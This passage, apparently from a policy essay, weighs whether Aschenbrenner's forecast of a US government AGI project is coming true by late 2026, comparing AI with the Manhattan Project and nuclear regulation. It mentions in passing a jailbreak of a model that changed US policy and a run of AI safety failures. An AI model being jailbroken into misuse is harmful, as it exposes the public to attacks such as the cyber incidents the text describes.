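The causes Aschenbrenner expected have partly appeared, but the government project he predicted has not begun. His prediction could still come true, since two years remain and he expected the government to act late. He points out that Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt led only to a feeble committee, which gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000. The full effort began in December 1941. If AI follows a similar schedule, the executive order of June 2026 could be a weak first step, as that committee was, with a full effort still to come.

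A government AI project is less likely than it seemed in 2024, partly because AI companies in 2026, unlike physicists in 1941, don't need the government's money. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about 0.4% of US output at their peak, equivalent to some $100 billion a year today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that investors had committed roughly that much each year to Stargate, a private data-centre project.

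In February 2026 the Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after a dispute over the company's refusal to let the military use its software without conditions. A government preparing to gather the country's best AI researchers into a national project would probably not begin by shutting out a leading developer. Still, the dispute was about who decides how the military uses AI, and Aschenbrenner's main argument is that the government will not leave such decisions to a chief executive.

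"Some form" of project is so loose that people could disagree in 2028 about whether the prediction came true. A fair test might require that the US government fund or direct most of the frontier training at one or more leading companies, and that the researchers hold security clearances. The Accord falls far short of that, because the companies still decide what to build and pay for it themselves.

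### Unlike nuclear technology, or no shock yet

One explanation for the low score is that governments correctly saw AI as a different kind of technology. Most AI is useful and harmless, private companies have the expertise, and rivals can copy a capability within months. The events of 2026 support this explanation. They included the intrusion at Hugging Face, a sharp rise in cyberattacks and a school strike that officials partly blamed on AI. Basu describes the Accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, yet that response was self-regulation.

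Another possible explanation is that no AI disaster has yet alarmed governments as Hiroshima did. This also has some support, because American policy changed quickly after a much smaller scare. In 2025 the Trump administration was removing controls that it considered burdens on innovation. A year later it ordered a company to cut off foreign users of two models, apparently because of one jailbreak. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, credits Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber with reshaping the administration's approach to AI. If a demonstration could change policy this much, a catastrophe could presumably change it more.

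It is also early to judge the comparison, because nuclear controls took years to develop. The Atomic Energy Act came one year after Hiroshima, the IAEA 12 years after and the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after. Counting from the announcement of Mythos in April 2026, only eight months had passed by December.

But the lack of a shock explains the missing laws and treaties better than it explains why frontier AI is privately owned. The US government owned the bomb before Hiroshima because it had paid for and run the project that built it. To own frontier AI, it would have to take over companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, which it might not do even after a large shock.

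The claim that governments are waiting for a shock also can't be proved wrong as it stands, because its supporters can call any event that changes nothing too small. They could fix this by naming a size beforehand, such as an event in which AI clearly played the main part and which killed at least 1,000 people or did $100 billion of damage. The test would be whether the United States required government permission for frontier training within two years of such an event. For illustration, someone who thinks only a shock is missing might put the chance of that requirement at 70%, while someone who thinks AI is fundamentally unlike nuclear technology might put it at 20%. The requirement would then favour the first view by 3.5 to 1, and its absence would favour the second by about 2.7 to 1 (0.8 / 0.3).

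Other government responses to such an event would help distinguish the two explanations. Mandatory clearances for researchers, an end to chip sales to China, or an agreement that let American and Chinese inspectors into each other's data centres would suggest that governments had only lacked a reason to act. Stricter liability, better cyber defence and separate rules for hospitals and banks would suggest that they see AI as a technology to regulate use by use, even after a disaster. If Congress passed something like Amodei's plan without a disaster, that would count against both explanations, because both assume that governments had no sufficient reason to act before one.
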